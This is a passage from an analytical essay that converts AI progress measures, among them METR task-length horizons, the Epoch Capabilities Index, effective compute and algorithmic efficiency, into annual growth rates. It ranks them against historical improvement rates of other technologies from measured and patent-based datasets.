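Changing the tasks raised k for the period since 2023 by about a quarter, even though most of the models were the same. On the new suite, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were 55% and 11% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

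The endpoint method gives a lower rate, with a k of about 1.7. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a 91-fold increase in 2.7 years.

Errors in the human times generally affect the horizons more than their growth rate. If every task really took twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the slope would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Only an error that varies with task length would change k much. For instance, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the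 true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### The shortage of long tasks

The new suite soon could not measure the best models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate since 2023.

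The interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks that such a model fails, and because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered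 useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Developers train models on coding and mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a computer can check automatically. A computer can also check METR's older tasks automatically, so k = 1.94 is the rate for the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do.

### Task length as a measure of performance

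Measuring AI agents against human work has a precedent in horsepower, which engineers used to compare steam engines with horses. A ten-horsepower engine can do the work of ten one-horsepower engines, but task lengths don't add up this way. METR points out that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the work splits easily among many people. A task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another, as when each fix to a complex program reveals a new problem. An agent with a ten-hour horizon can therefore do something that ten agents with one-hour horizons may not be able to do together, and nobody knows how much more valuable that is.

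The time horizon also doesn't measure performance per dollar. METR limits how many tokens an agent can use but tries to make the limit high enough not to hold the agent back. The horizon grew about 17× a year from 2024. If the cost of running the best model on METR's tasks rose 3× to 18× a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found on other benchmarks, the horizon per dollar grew at most about 6× a year, and possibly not at all. Those benchmarks differ from METR's tasks, so this is only a rough indication of how much cost could matter.

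Leaving out cost wouldn't by itself disqualify the time horizon, because several of the MIT group's metrics, such as kilobits per second, leave it out too. But a doubling of task length may not always be the same increase in difficulty, whereas a kilobit is the same amount of data at any link speed.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve rises steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did on all twelve measures they tried.

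The flat stretch makes the rate since 2023 harder to interpret, because that series begins inside it. Task length doubled 6.5 times between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes), and 3.1 of those doublings came before the 30-minute mark. Almost half of the growth on the logarithmic plot therefore comes from the stretch where longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

METR's main reply to doubts about the trend is that an exponential fits the data well. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which accelerates toward infinity at a fixed date. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. The good fit is strong evidence that the logarithm of task length has risen steadily, but it doesn't show that equal steps in that logarithm are equal steps in ability.

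METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields of work, with different absolute horizons. This makes it less likely that the growth is peculiar to one set of programming tasks. The support is uneven, though, because the method depends on the time a task takes humans predicting whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian recount that this connection is strong in METR's software suite but was weak when METR tried video understanding. In separate work, Mertens and colleagues found it weak across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

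A weak connection between task length and success can also inflate k. From the formula for the horizon, k equals 0.693 times the yearly rise in α (ability), divided by β (how strongly success depends on length). If α rises by 2 a year, the horizon grows about 7× a year when β is 0.7 and more than 50× a year when β is 0.35.

### The same progress on a straight line

Epoch AI's main measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), grew out of the combined score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and does without human time altogether. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, sets out its formula, which can be written as

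ln(score/(1 − score)) = a·(C − D)

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores. With a equal to 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two are 3 units apart.

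On this index, progress at the frontier is linear. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Neither figure has a k, because the zero of the index is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. Dividing 14 by GPT-5's current score of 150 gives growth of 9% a year, about the same as wind turbines in the MIT data, but the same models would give a different percentage on Epoch AI's original scale, where GPT-5 scored 2.7.

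Undoing the logarithm gives a different rate for each benchmark. If C rises by 14 points a year, the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark multiply by exp(14a) each year, so k is 14a, and a varies between benchmarks.

The time horizon involves the same conversion, but with one set of tasks and one β. Its exponential growth is a steady rise in the ability score α, converted to minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their own ability scores without converting them to minutes and rescaled the axis, the result was almost identical to METR's logarithmic plot. The same models' progress therefore looks linear in ability points and exponential in hours.

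Lewis argues that neither picture measures capability itself. If hours were the right scale, the gain of almost seven hours from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before Opus 4.5, which added up to little more than five. The index's intervals depend on assuming a logistic curve of the same shape for every benchmark, but other curves can fit the data as well. Lewis accepts that switching curves would leave the broad trend much the same, but considers benchmark design a more serious problem. Designers aim for tests that separate current models, so changes in the tests could be mistaken for changes in the models.

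That objection applies to the apparent speed-up in 2024, which shows up in both the time horizon and the ECI. Lewis suggests a shared flaw in measurement could explain it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers a narrower reading. It reports acceleration on three measures, all weighted toward programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a test that allows no external tools. A real speed-up confined to easily checked work would explain both results. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change on that test.

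### METR's study of progress at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for a second speed-up. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

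The main public evidence is the AECI, which Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes as Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR compared the index's slope since October 2025 with its earlier slope. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the figures in the table.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
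|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2×, plausibly 1.3–3× |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

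Part of the increase may also come from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. A jump raises the average growth rate for the year in which it occurs, but only a steeper slope would keep that rate higher in later years.

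METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

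"Twice as fast" is a ratio of two slopes, so it makes sense even on an index with an arbitrary zero, just as a room can warm twice as fast as before whether we measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But to get k from this ratio, we'd have to assume that each point on the index corresponds to a fixed number of doublings of the time horizon. Doubling the k of 2.86 measured since 2024 would then give 5.7, or growth of about 300× a year.

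Evidence from actual work suggests that such conversions overstate time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from ECI scores with the lengths of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not change k, because it would shift every point by the same factor, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

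### What a ranking can use

Algorithmic efficiency and the price of a fixed score are measured at constant performance, which largely avoids the problem of scale. With the time horizon, performance varies, so k depends on how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty.

Task length can still be ranked provisionally, since minutes have a true zero and the MIT group also ranks technologies by the output of a single system. The k of 1.29 for the full record, with an interval of 1.14 to 1.56 from the original suite, is a better choice than the k of 1.94 for the period since 2023, because it covers a longer period and less of its growth falls within the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The ECI and METR's estimate for Anthropic must be left out of the ranking.

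## Effective compute: multiplying hardware, spending and algorithms

A developer can improve a model by training it with more compute or by finding methods that need less. Forecasters combine the two in one quantity, effective compute, which Ho's review for Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 5× a year and efficiency about 3×, effective compute grows about 15× a year, a k of 2.71. That is more than three times the k of DNA sequencing, but nearly half of effective compute's k comes from growth in spending.

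### Why forecasters multiply

Suppose a developer trained its best model last year with 10²⁶ FLOP. This year it uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its new methods need only a third as much compute for the same result. With last year's methods, an equally good model would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 15 times the compute used last year, although the chips did only five times as much arithmetic.

Forecasters mainly use effective compute to predict when AI will reach some level of ability. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes several of these forecasts. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, then projected when effective compute would reach that amount. Her median date for human-level AI was 2050. Tom Davidson later estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to automate all tasks than to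 automate 20% of them. The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to automate all of a company's coding.

In 2023, Epoch AI built a forecast of AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In the model, such AI becomes possible in the first year when

A·I·F > T

where I is spending on the largest training run, F is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2022, and T is the effective compute required. The default settings gave a 57% chance by 2030, though Epoch AI presented this as an extrapolation of trends rather than its overall view. The model limits both A and I, since neither can grow exponentially forever.

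Companies have used effective compute in their safety rules. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which later versions replaced, a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully tested model was enough to require full testing again. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown 35× a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take less than five months. The 35× is the product of 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the initial training. The last factor was an informal estimate, and without it the product is about 12×.

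Anthropic also defined a dramatic acceleration as two years of normal progress in one, and used the 35× figure to calculate the threshold. Doubling the speed of progress doubles k and squares the annual factor, so the threshold was 35², or roughly 1,000×. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates the same idea with 3× for compute and 3× for algorithms, which multiply to 9× a year, or 81× at double speed. "Twice as fast" can therefore mean 81× or roughly 1,000× a year, depending on which factors one multiplies.

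Guesses about what would happen if AI took over AI research also use effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* forecasts roughly a millionfold gain in the first year. That is a k of 13.8, or about five years of progress at 15× a year.

### The sum and its parts

Training compute is spending multiplied by the computation that a dollar buys, so effective compute has three factors.

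| Part | Annual factor | k | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5 | 1.25 | 46% |
| AI chips, performance per dollar | 1.49 | 0.40 | 15% |
| Algorithms and data | 3 | 1.10 | 40% |
| Product of the three | 15.6 | 2.75 | |
| Training compute × algorithms | 15 | 2.71 | |

The two totals differ because multiplying the growth rates for spending and chips gives 5.2× a year, while Epoch AI measures 5× for training compute. The chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. The chip figure also compares advertised speed with purchase price, but chips never reach their advertised speed, and training costs include electricity and the value that chips lose during a run. The gap of 0.04 in k is small next to the uncertainty in training compute alone, which has an interval of 4× to 6×.

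Figures for OpenAI give a similar split. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would triple its spending on compute in 2026, to $50 billion, according to Epoch AI. Forecasts of OpenAI's power capacity suggest that its computing capacity will grow about 4×. Spending would then account for 79% of that growth, compared with 78% of the growth in training compute, although OpenAI's total also includes the chips that serve its customers.

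The factor of 3 for algorithms is rounded from Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares their estimate with Dario Amodei's guess of 4× and with the 3× attributed to algorithms in an analysis of AI prices. The three figures correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price analysis concerns the cost of running models rather than training them.

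Some estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher, but they don't belong in this multiplication. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would imply that effective compute grows 300× a year. The 60× is a catch-up rate, which often depends on distillation, or training on a larger model's output. Ho points out that distillation makes it possible to match that model with less compute but doesn't let the same compute reach higher capabilities. Multiplying the compute of the largest training run by 60 would therefore include gains that are available only to models catching up.

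### Removing the spending

Effective compute per dollar grows about 4.5× a year (a k of 1.50), which is the 1.49× from chips multiplied by the 3× from algorithms. Dividing the 15× total by the 3.5× growth in spending gives 4.3× instead, because of the mismatch in the totals.

Only the gains from hardware and algorithms resemble the improvement rate of a technology, because a bigger budget buys more of a technology without making it better. With these gains alone, at 4.5× a year, a developer that kept its budget at $100 million a year could buy about 1,800 times as much effective compute after five years. With spending growth included, at 15× a year, effective compute would grow about 760,000-fold over the same period, but the yearly budget would have to rise to more than $50 billion.

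### Whether the factors are independent

Removing spending this way works only if algorithms would have improved just as fast on a flat budget. Let G(C) be the number of times more compute that older methods would need to match a model trained with C. Effective compute is then C·G(C). If G is the same at every scale, the values of k simply add. If G is also proportional to C^b, the rate becomes

k(effective) = (1 + b)·k(compute) + k(algorithmic gains at fixed compute)

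and part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute.

In their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues traced 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help large models more, which suggests that b is well above zero. A flat budget would remove less than 88% of the gain, because those changes also help somewhat at small scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives a more useful comparison based on the same work. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7.

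Roughly half of the algorithmic k depended on growing compute, because the logarithm of 155 is about half that of 21,400. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain by 2023 at perhaps 20× rather than 3,360×, which raises the share that depended on growing compute to 63%.

Suppose half of the algorithms' k of 1.10 depends on scale. The exponent b is then 0.55/1.61, or 0.34, not far from the 0.39 in the comparison of LSTMs with transformers. If spending stopped growing, compute would rise only as fast as chips improve, at a k of 0.40, and the scale-dependent part of the gain would shrink from 0.55 to 0.14. Effective compute per dollar would grow at a k of 0.40 + 0.55 + 0.14 = 1.09, or about 3× a year instead of 4.5×. Spending would account for about 60% of the growth in effective compute, rather than 46%.

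The 15× figure still fairly describes past progress in the largest runs, because their compute was growing. The adjustment changes only the estimate of how much of that progress would have happened on a flat budget.

The table repeats the calculation with other algorithmic factors, including the original estimate of 2.2 by Gundlach and colleagues and Ho's best guess of 10.

| Algorithmic factor | With spending | Without spending | Without spending, if half the gain depends on scale |
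|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 11× (k = 2.40) | 3.3× (1.19) | 2.4× (0.89) |
| 3 | 15× (2.71) | 4.5× (1.50) | 3.0× (1.09) |
| 10 | 50× (3.91) | 15× (2.70) | 6.3× (1.84) |

The choice of algorithmic factor affects k more than the adjustment for scale does. When spending is excluded, raising the factor from 2.2 to 10 increases k by 1.5, while the adjustment lowers it by 0.3 to 0.9.

The half is a rough figure. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each token, save a constant factor of two. Forethought cites two studies that found savings of 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the savings rose with compute, which would make the dependent share larger. By contrast, it also cites a paper claiming that filtering the training text helps with little compute but does harm with enough of it. Nobody has measured how the savings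 from reinforcement learning change with scale. Forethought thinks they probably grow, since a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce its successes.

Spending may also help researchers discover better methods. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. Without growing budgets, researchers might also have invented new methods more slowly, so even 3× a year could be too high.

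Algorithmic gains can also overlap with one another, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Anthropic's 35× could be too high because it multiplies gains from initial training by gains from later refinement as if they were independent.

### Compounding other technologies the same way

AI's 15× a year (a k of 2.71) is a product of several factors, so it should be ranked against growth in the solar capacity that people install rather than against the price of panels alone. That capacity grew 1.5× a year at its peak, a k of 0.41. The watts that a dollar buys have grown at a k of about 0.10, which leaves 0.31 for spending. Spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of solar's growth, almost the same share as in training compute. This split is approximate, because the price trend covers several decades and the installation figure covers only the fastest period.

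Installed solar capacity also describes a whole industry, while training compute tracks the largest single projects. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is a closer match, and Epoch AI finds that it grows 2.5× a year. Multiplying by 3 to account for better algorithms gives 7.5× a year, a k of 2.01. AI is still far ahead of solar on this measure, but 0.52 of its k comes from higher spending on chips.

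Even excluding growth in spending, AI's 4.5× a year combines progress in two technologies, chips and training methods, while most entries in the older datasets cover only one. Linear programming is a fairer comparison, because its users also gained from both hardware and algorithms. The algorithms in a leading program improved at a k of about 1.0 between 1988 and 1995, and computing per dollar improved at a k of 0.74 between 1985 and 1995, according to Nordhaus's series. Adding the two gives a k of about 1.7, or between five- and sixfold a year, slightly faster than AI's k of 1.50.

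Linear programming improved exceptionally fast in those years, and the pace didn't last. From about 2001 to 2020, its algorithms and hardware together had a k of only about 0.27. A more typical pair would be the median algorithm family, with a k of 0.25 for problems with a billion inputs, and computing hardware, which has averaged 0.40 since the war. Together they come to 0.65, or 1.9× a year. AI's rate is well above that, with or without the adjustment for scale.

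The adjustment probably also applies to older software, since the median algorithm in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved faster on larger problems. Cheaper computers let people tackle larger problems, where the same algorithms gave them larger gains, much as the transformer did for AI developers.

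## Ranking the AI rates against the datasets

Each AI measure now has a k on the same scale as the older technologies, so we can rank it among them. The table does this for three datasets: the 30 domains that Triulzi and Magee measured by performance, the 53 cost series that Farmer and Lafond kept, and the 1,757 rates that Singh and colleagues predicted from patents. Fifth place means that four technologies are faster. The brackets show the places for the two ends of the range for k.

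| AI measure | k (range) | Counts as an improvement rate? | Among 30 performance rates | Among 53 cost rates | Among 1,757 predicted rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, performance per dollar | 0.40 (0.31–0.51) | Yes | 5th (2nd–11th) | 5th (3rd–6th) | about 180th (130th–240th) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.04 (0.45–2.30) | Yes | 1st (1st–4th) | 1st (1st–4th) | about 40th (1st–150th) |
| Price of a fixed capability | 1.53 (0.51–2.54) | Yes | 1st (1st–2nd) | 1st (1st–3rd) | 19th (1st–130th) |
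| Task length since 2019 | 1.29 (1.14–1.56) | Provisionally | 1st | 1st | about 25th (18th–35th) |
| Task length since 2023 | 1.94 (1.57–2.37) | No, short record | 1st | 1st | 7th (1st–18th) |
| Effective compute per dollar | 1.50 (0.89–2.70) | No, two technologies combined | 1st | 1st | 19th (1st–55th) |
| Training compute | 1.61 (1.39–1.79) | No, mostly spending | 1st | 1st | 17th (13th–22nd) |
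| Effective compute | 2.71 (2.40–3.91) | No, includes spending | 1st | 1st | 1st |

The ranges for chips, task length and training compute are statistical intervals. The other ranges run from the lowest reasonable estimate to the highest, so they are wider and harder to interpret.

Chips are the only AI measure whose central estimate falls inside the measured range. At Epoch AI's rate of 0.40, they improve more slowly than optical fibre, wireless communication, MRI scanning and memory chips, and faster than the other 26 performance domains. In the cost data, they rank behind DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors and memory chips. Their rank is similar in all three datasets, ahead of 87% of the performance domains, 92% of the cost series and about 90% of the predicted rates.

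The datasets rank the other AI rates differently. Algorithmic efficiency, task length and the price of a fixed capability all come first in both measured datasets. In the patent data, dozens of technologies rank ahead of algorithmic efficiency and 18 rank ahead of the price of a fixed capability, though both are still in roughly the top 1 to 2%.

The three AI rates don't have equally secure leads over the measured technologies. The k of algorithmic efficiency is 1.6 times that of optical fibre but only 1.2 times that of DNA sequencing, and its lowest estimate, 0.45, would put it level with memory chips. The lowest estimate for price also falls within the measured range. Only task length has a range entirely above every measured technology, but it is also the least clearly an improvement rate.

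### Where the places in the patent data come from

Singh and colleagues name only the 20 fastest domains, the 50 largest and the 20 slowest, so ranks down to 20th are exact and lower ranks are estimates. The twentieth-fastest domain has a k of 1.42, and 201 domains have a k above 0.365. A smooth curve between those two points gives 34 to 46 domains above 1.04, depending on the curve's shape.

Counting only the named domains gives a minimum of 26. The true number is almost certainly higher, because most fast domains are too small to be among the fifty largest, which include only three of the twenty fastest.

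Gundlach and colleagues give a rate for AI's algorithms of about 1.10, which is a tripling every year. The same curve puts 31 to 40 domains above that rate, and at least 24 named domains are faster, so a tripling would rank somewhere in the thirties.

### Other comparisons of AI with older technologies

In its 2020 study of image recognition, OpenAI suggested comparing AI's efficiency with DNA sequencing, transistor density and solar energy, which it said doubled every 10 months, two years and six years respectively. These are k values of 0.83, 0.35 and 0.12. AI's k for matching AlexNet is 0.54, the second highest of the four. By this early measure, AI would also rank second among the thirty performance domains and third among the cost series.

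According to Epoch AI's summary of the study by Ho and colleagues, language models gained efficiency faster than many other fields of computing, and faster than Moore's law. The comparison with Moore's law holds only narrowly at the slow end of the wider interval from the updated data, a k of 0.38. Later in the summary, Epoch AI also claims that language models improved faster than other software domains in general, which is too strong because linear programming improved about as fast between 1988 and 1995.

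Roodman and Bye make the strongest claim, that AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology. Both measured datasets support the direction of this claim, but the size of AI's lead is less certain. Roodman and Bye put AI's rate at four times that of DNA sequencing. The ratio is 1.8 if we use 1.53 for AI and Farmer and Lafond's 0.84 for sequencing.

A chart by the investment firm BOND also shows the cost of AI falling faster than the costs of electricity and computer memory did, but it is weak evidence. Each line starts in the first year with available data, which isn't necessarily the year the technology appeared. The chart therefore compares AI's first years on sale, when prices fall fastest, with whichever years of data survive for the older technologies.

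The patent-based estimate for AI as a whole ranks second among the thirty performance domains, behind optical fibre. It would rank roughly 75th to 150th among the 1,757 predicted rates.

### How easily the places change

Misreading the patent data's percentages as ordinary yearly growth would change the rankings. A yearly tripling, which is 200% growth, would rank fourth instead of in the thirties. Algorithmic efficiency, at 183% a year, would move from about 40th to 11th. Task length and the price of a fixed capability would both overtake the fastest domain on the list, which neither does when the percentages are read correctly.

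Ranks near the top are also sensitive to small changes in rate, because six domains have rates between 1.928 and 1.964. The rate for task length since 2023 is in this range. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for that period. A doubling time of 132 days would put task length 10th, and 128 days would put it 4th.

The starting year matters more. From 2024 onwards, METR's trend has a k of 2.86, faster than any of the 1,757 domains. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts the recent trend at tenfold growth a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Tenfold growth is a k of 2.30, just above the 2.29 predicted for the fastest domain. That difference is too small to be meaningful, since the highest prediction ranges from 2.16 to 2.62 in other versions of the patent method.

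The rank of algorithmic efficiency depends on which study is used. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's evidence review for Epoch AI, lists central estimates from 3× to 20× a year.

| Estimate of algorithmic efficiency | k | Place among 1,757 predicted rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.10 | in the thirties |
| 6× a year | 1.79 | 13th |
| 10× a year | 2.30 | 1st, narrowly |
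| 20× a year | 3.00 | 1st |

The catch-up rate of 60× a year from MIRI has a k of 4.09, close to the maximum the patent formula can produce.

### Two tests for an outlier

"Outlier" can mean that a rate is beyond anything in the dataset, or that it would be very unlikely if it came from the same distribution as the others. These two tests give different results.

Algorithmic efficiency, task length and the price of a fixed capability are outliers among the measured technologies by the first test, but chips are not. None of the four is an outlier among the predicted rates.

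This test depends heavily on the size of the dataset, because a longer list is more likely to contain something extreme. Coming first among thirty technologies is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the patent predictions are right and about 40 of the 1,757 domains improve faster than AI's algorithms. A random sample of thirty domains would miss all 40 about half the time, and algorithmic efficiency would then look like an outlier.

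The second test depends on how improvement rates are distributed. They are strongly skewed, with many technologies improving slowly and a few very fast, so the usual rule of counting standard deviations from the average doesn't work. In the patent data, k averages 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so three standard deviations above the average is 0.98. If the rates followed a bell curve, two or three of the 1,757 domains would be above that level, but the paper names at least 27.

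A log-normal distribution is a better choice. It assumes that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve. For the thirty measured domains, ln k has an average of −1.90 and a standard deviation of 0.98. For algorithmic efficiency, ln k is 0.04, which is 1.98 standard deviations above the average. Under this distribution, the chance of a rate at least that high is 2.4%, or 1 in 42.

Singh and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to their predicted rates, with a shape of 0.942, a location of 0.018 and a scale of 0.101. The number of standard deviations is then

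z = ln((k − 0.018)/0.101)/0.942

For algorithmic efficiency, z is 2.45, a chance of 1 in 140.

They also fitted a curve to the average patent centralities from which they calculated the rates. The curve is an exponentially modified Gaussian, a bell curve with its right-hand side stretched out. Applying the patent formula to this curve gives a third set of chances.

| AI measure | k | Log-normal, 30 measured rates | Log-normal, 1,757 predicted rates | Centrality curve, 1,757 predicted rates |
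|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, performance per dollar | 0.40 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 11 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.04 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 40 |
| Task length since 2019 | 1.29 | 1 in 72 | 1 in 275 | 1 in 53 |
| Price of a fixed capability | 1.53 | 1 in 115 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 67 |
| Tenfold a year | 2.30 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 115 |

If an outlier is a rate with less than a 1 in 100 chance, the price of a fixed capability is just an outlier when compared with the measured rates, but algorithmic efficiency and task length are not. All three are outliers under the published log-normal, and none is under the centrality curve. Chips are far from being an outlier in all three comparisons.

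The published log-normal makes AI look more unusual than it is, because its upper tail is too thin. It predicts about 10 domains above 1.10, where the paper names 24, and about 5 above 1.42, where there are 20. The centrality curve's tail is too thick at the very top. It predicts 29 domains at or above 1.42, which is closer, but also 15 at or above 2.29, where there is only one. Neither curve matches the real distribution, which has many domains between about 1.4 and 2.0 and almost none above that.

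How rare the measured AI rates appear depends on which other technologies are in the dataset. Hybrid corn, at 0.012, improves so slowly that including it widens the distribution. Without it, the chance of a rate as high as 1.53 falls from 1 in 115 to 1 in 200.

Comparing AI with only the faster technologies would allow for the fact that people expect software to improve faster than corn, but choosing technologies because they improve at similar speeds makes the spread artificially narrow, so almost anything faster looks extreme. A log-normal fitted to the thirteen domains with a k of 0.24 or more, mostly in computing, communications and medical imaging, makes algorithmic efficiency a 1 in 15,000 event. The same fit gives odds of about 1 in 800 against a rate of 0.84, even though DNA sequencing, one of the thirteen, reached that rate soon after its series in the performance data ended.

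### Why the datasets disagree

The rankings differ mostly because of software. The two measured datasets include no software, so they compare AI's algorithms with hardware, materials and energy. In the patent data, the top twenty domains are all software. Of the 26 named domains that improve faster than algorithmic efficiency, 25 are in computing or telecommunications.

No one has measured those rates. Singh and colleagues calibrated their formula on domains whose fastest measured rate was 0.651, but it produced higher rates for at least 28 named domains and probably for 75 to 110 in total. Every domain that outranks AI's algorithms is in this group. The patent data can therefore show that other technologies improve as fast as AI's algorithms only if the formula remains accurate far above the rates used to fit it.

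Some of the predictions are hard to believe when extended over a decade. Liquid-crystal display design, the exception among the 26, has a predicted k of 1.29. At that rate, displays would get nearly 400,000 times better in ten years, and it is hard to think of any measure of a screen that has improved that much. Network management, at 2.29, would improve more than eight-billion-fold. Optical fibre, the fastest of the domains with a measured performance rate, would improve about 670-fold.

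Even a moderate error in the formula would change the ranking. If it overstates the fastest rates by a factor of 1.5, the price of a fixed capability moves to first place. A factor of 1.8 does the same for task length, and 2.2 for algorithmic efficiency. The formula overstated the rate for electronic computation about threefold. If it overstates the fastest rates by as much, the top predicted rate falls to 0.74, between optical fibre and DNA sequencing, and most of the disagreement between the datasets disappears.

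Measurements of older algorithms provide a partial check on the predicted rates. In the six fields that Grace studied, algorithms and hardware together had a k of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, if hardware kept pace with Moore's law. That is far below the predicted rates for the fastest software. Singh and colleagues present it as a finding that their software rates are higher than those observed for many algorithms, but the difference could equally mean that their formula overestimates the rates.

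Some software does improve very fast, though. The fastest 14% of algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's survey had measured rates of improvement above even the highest rate predicted from patents. Most of those families owe their averages to one or two large jumps rather than steady progress, which makes them awkward to compare with a trend line.

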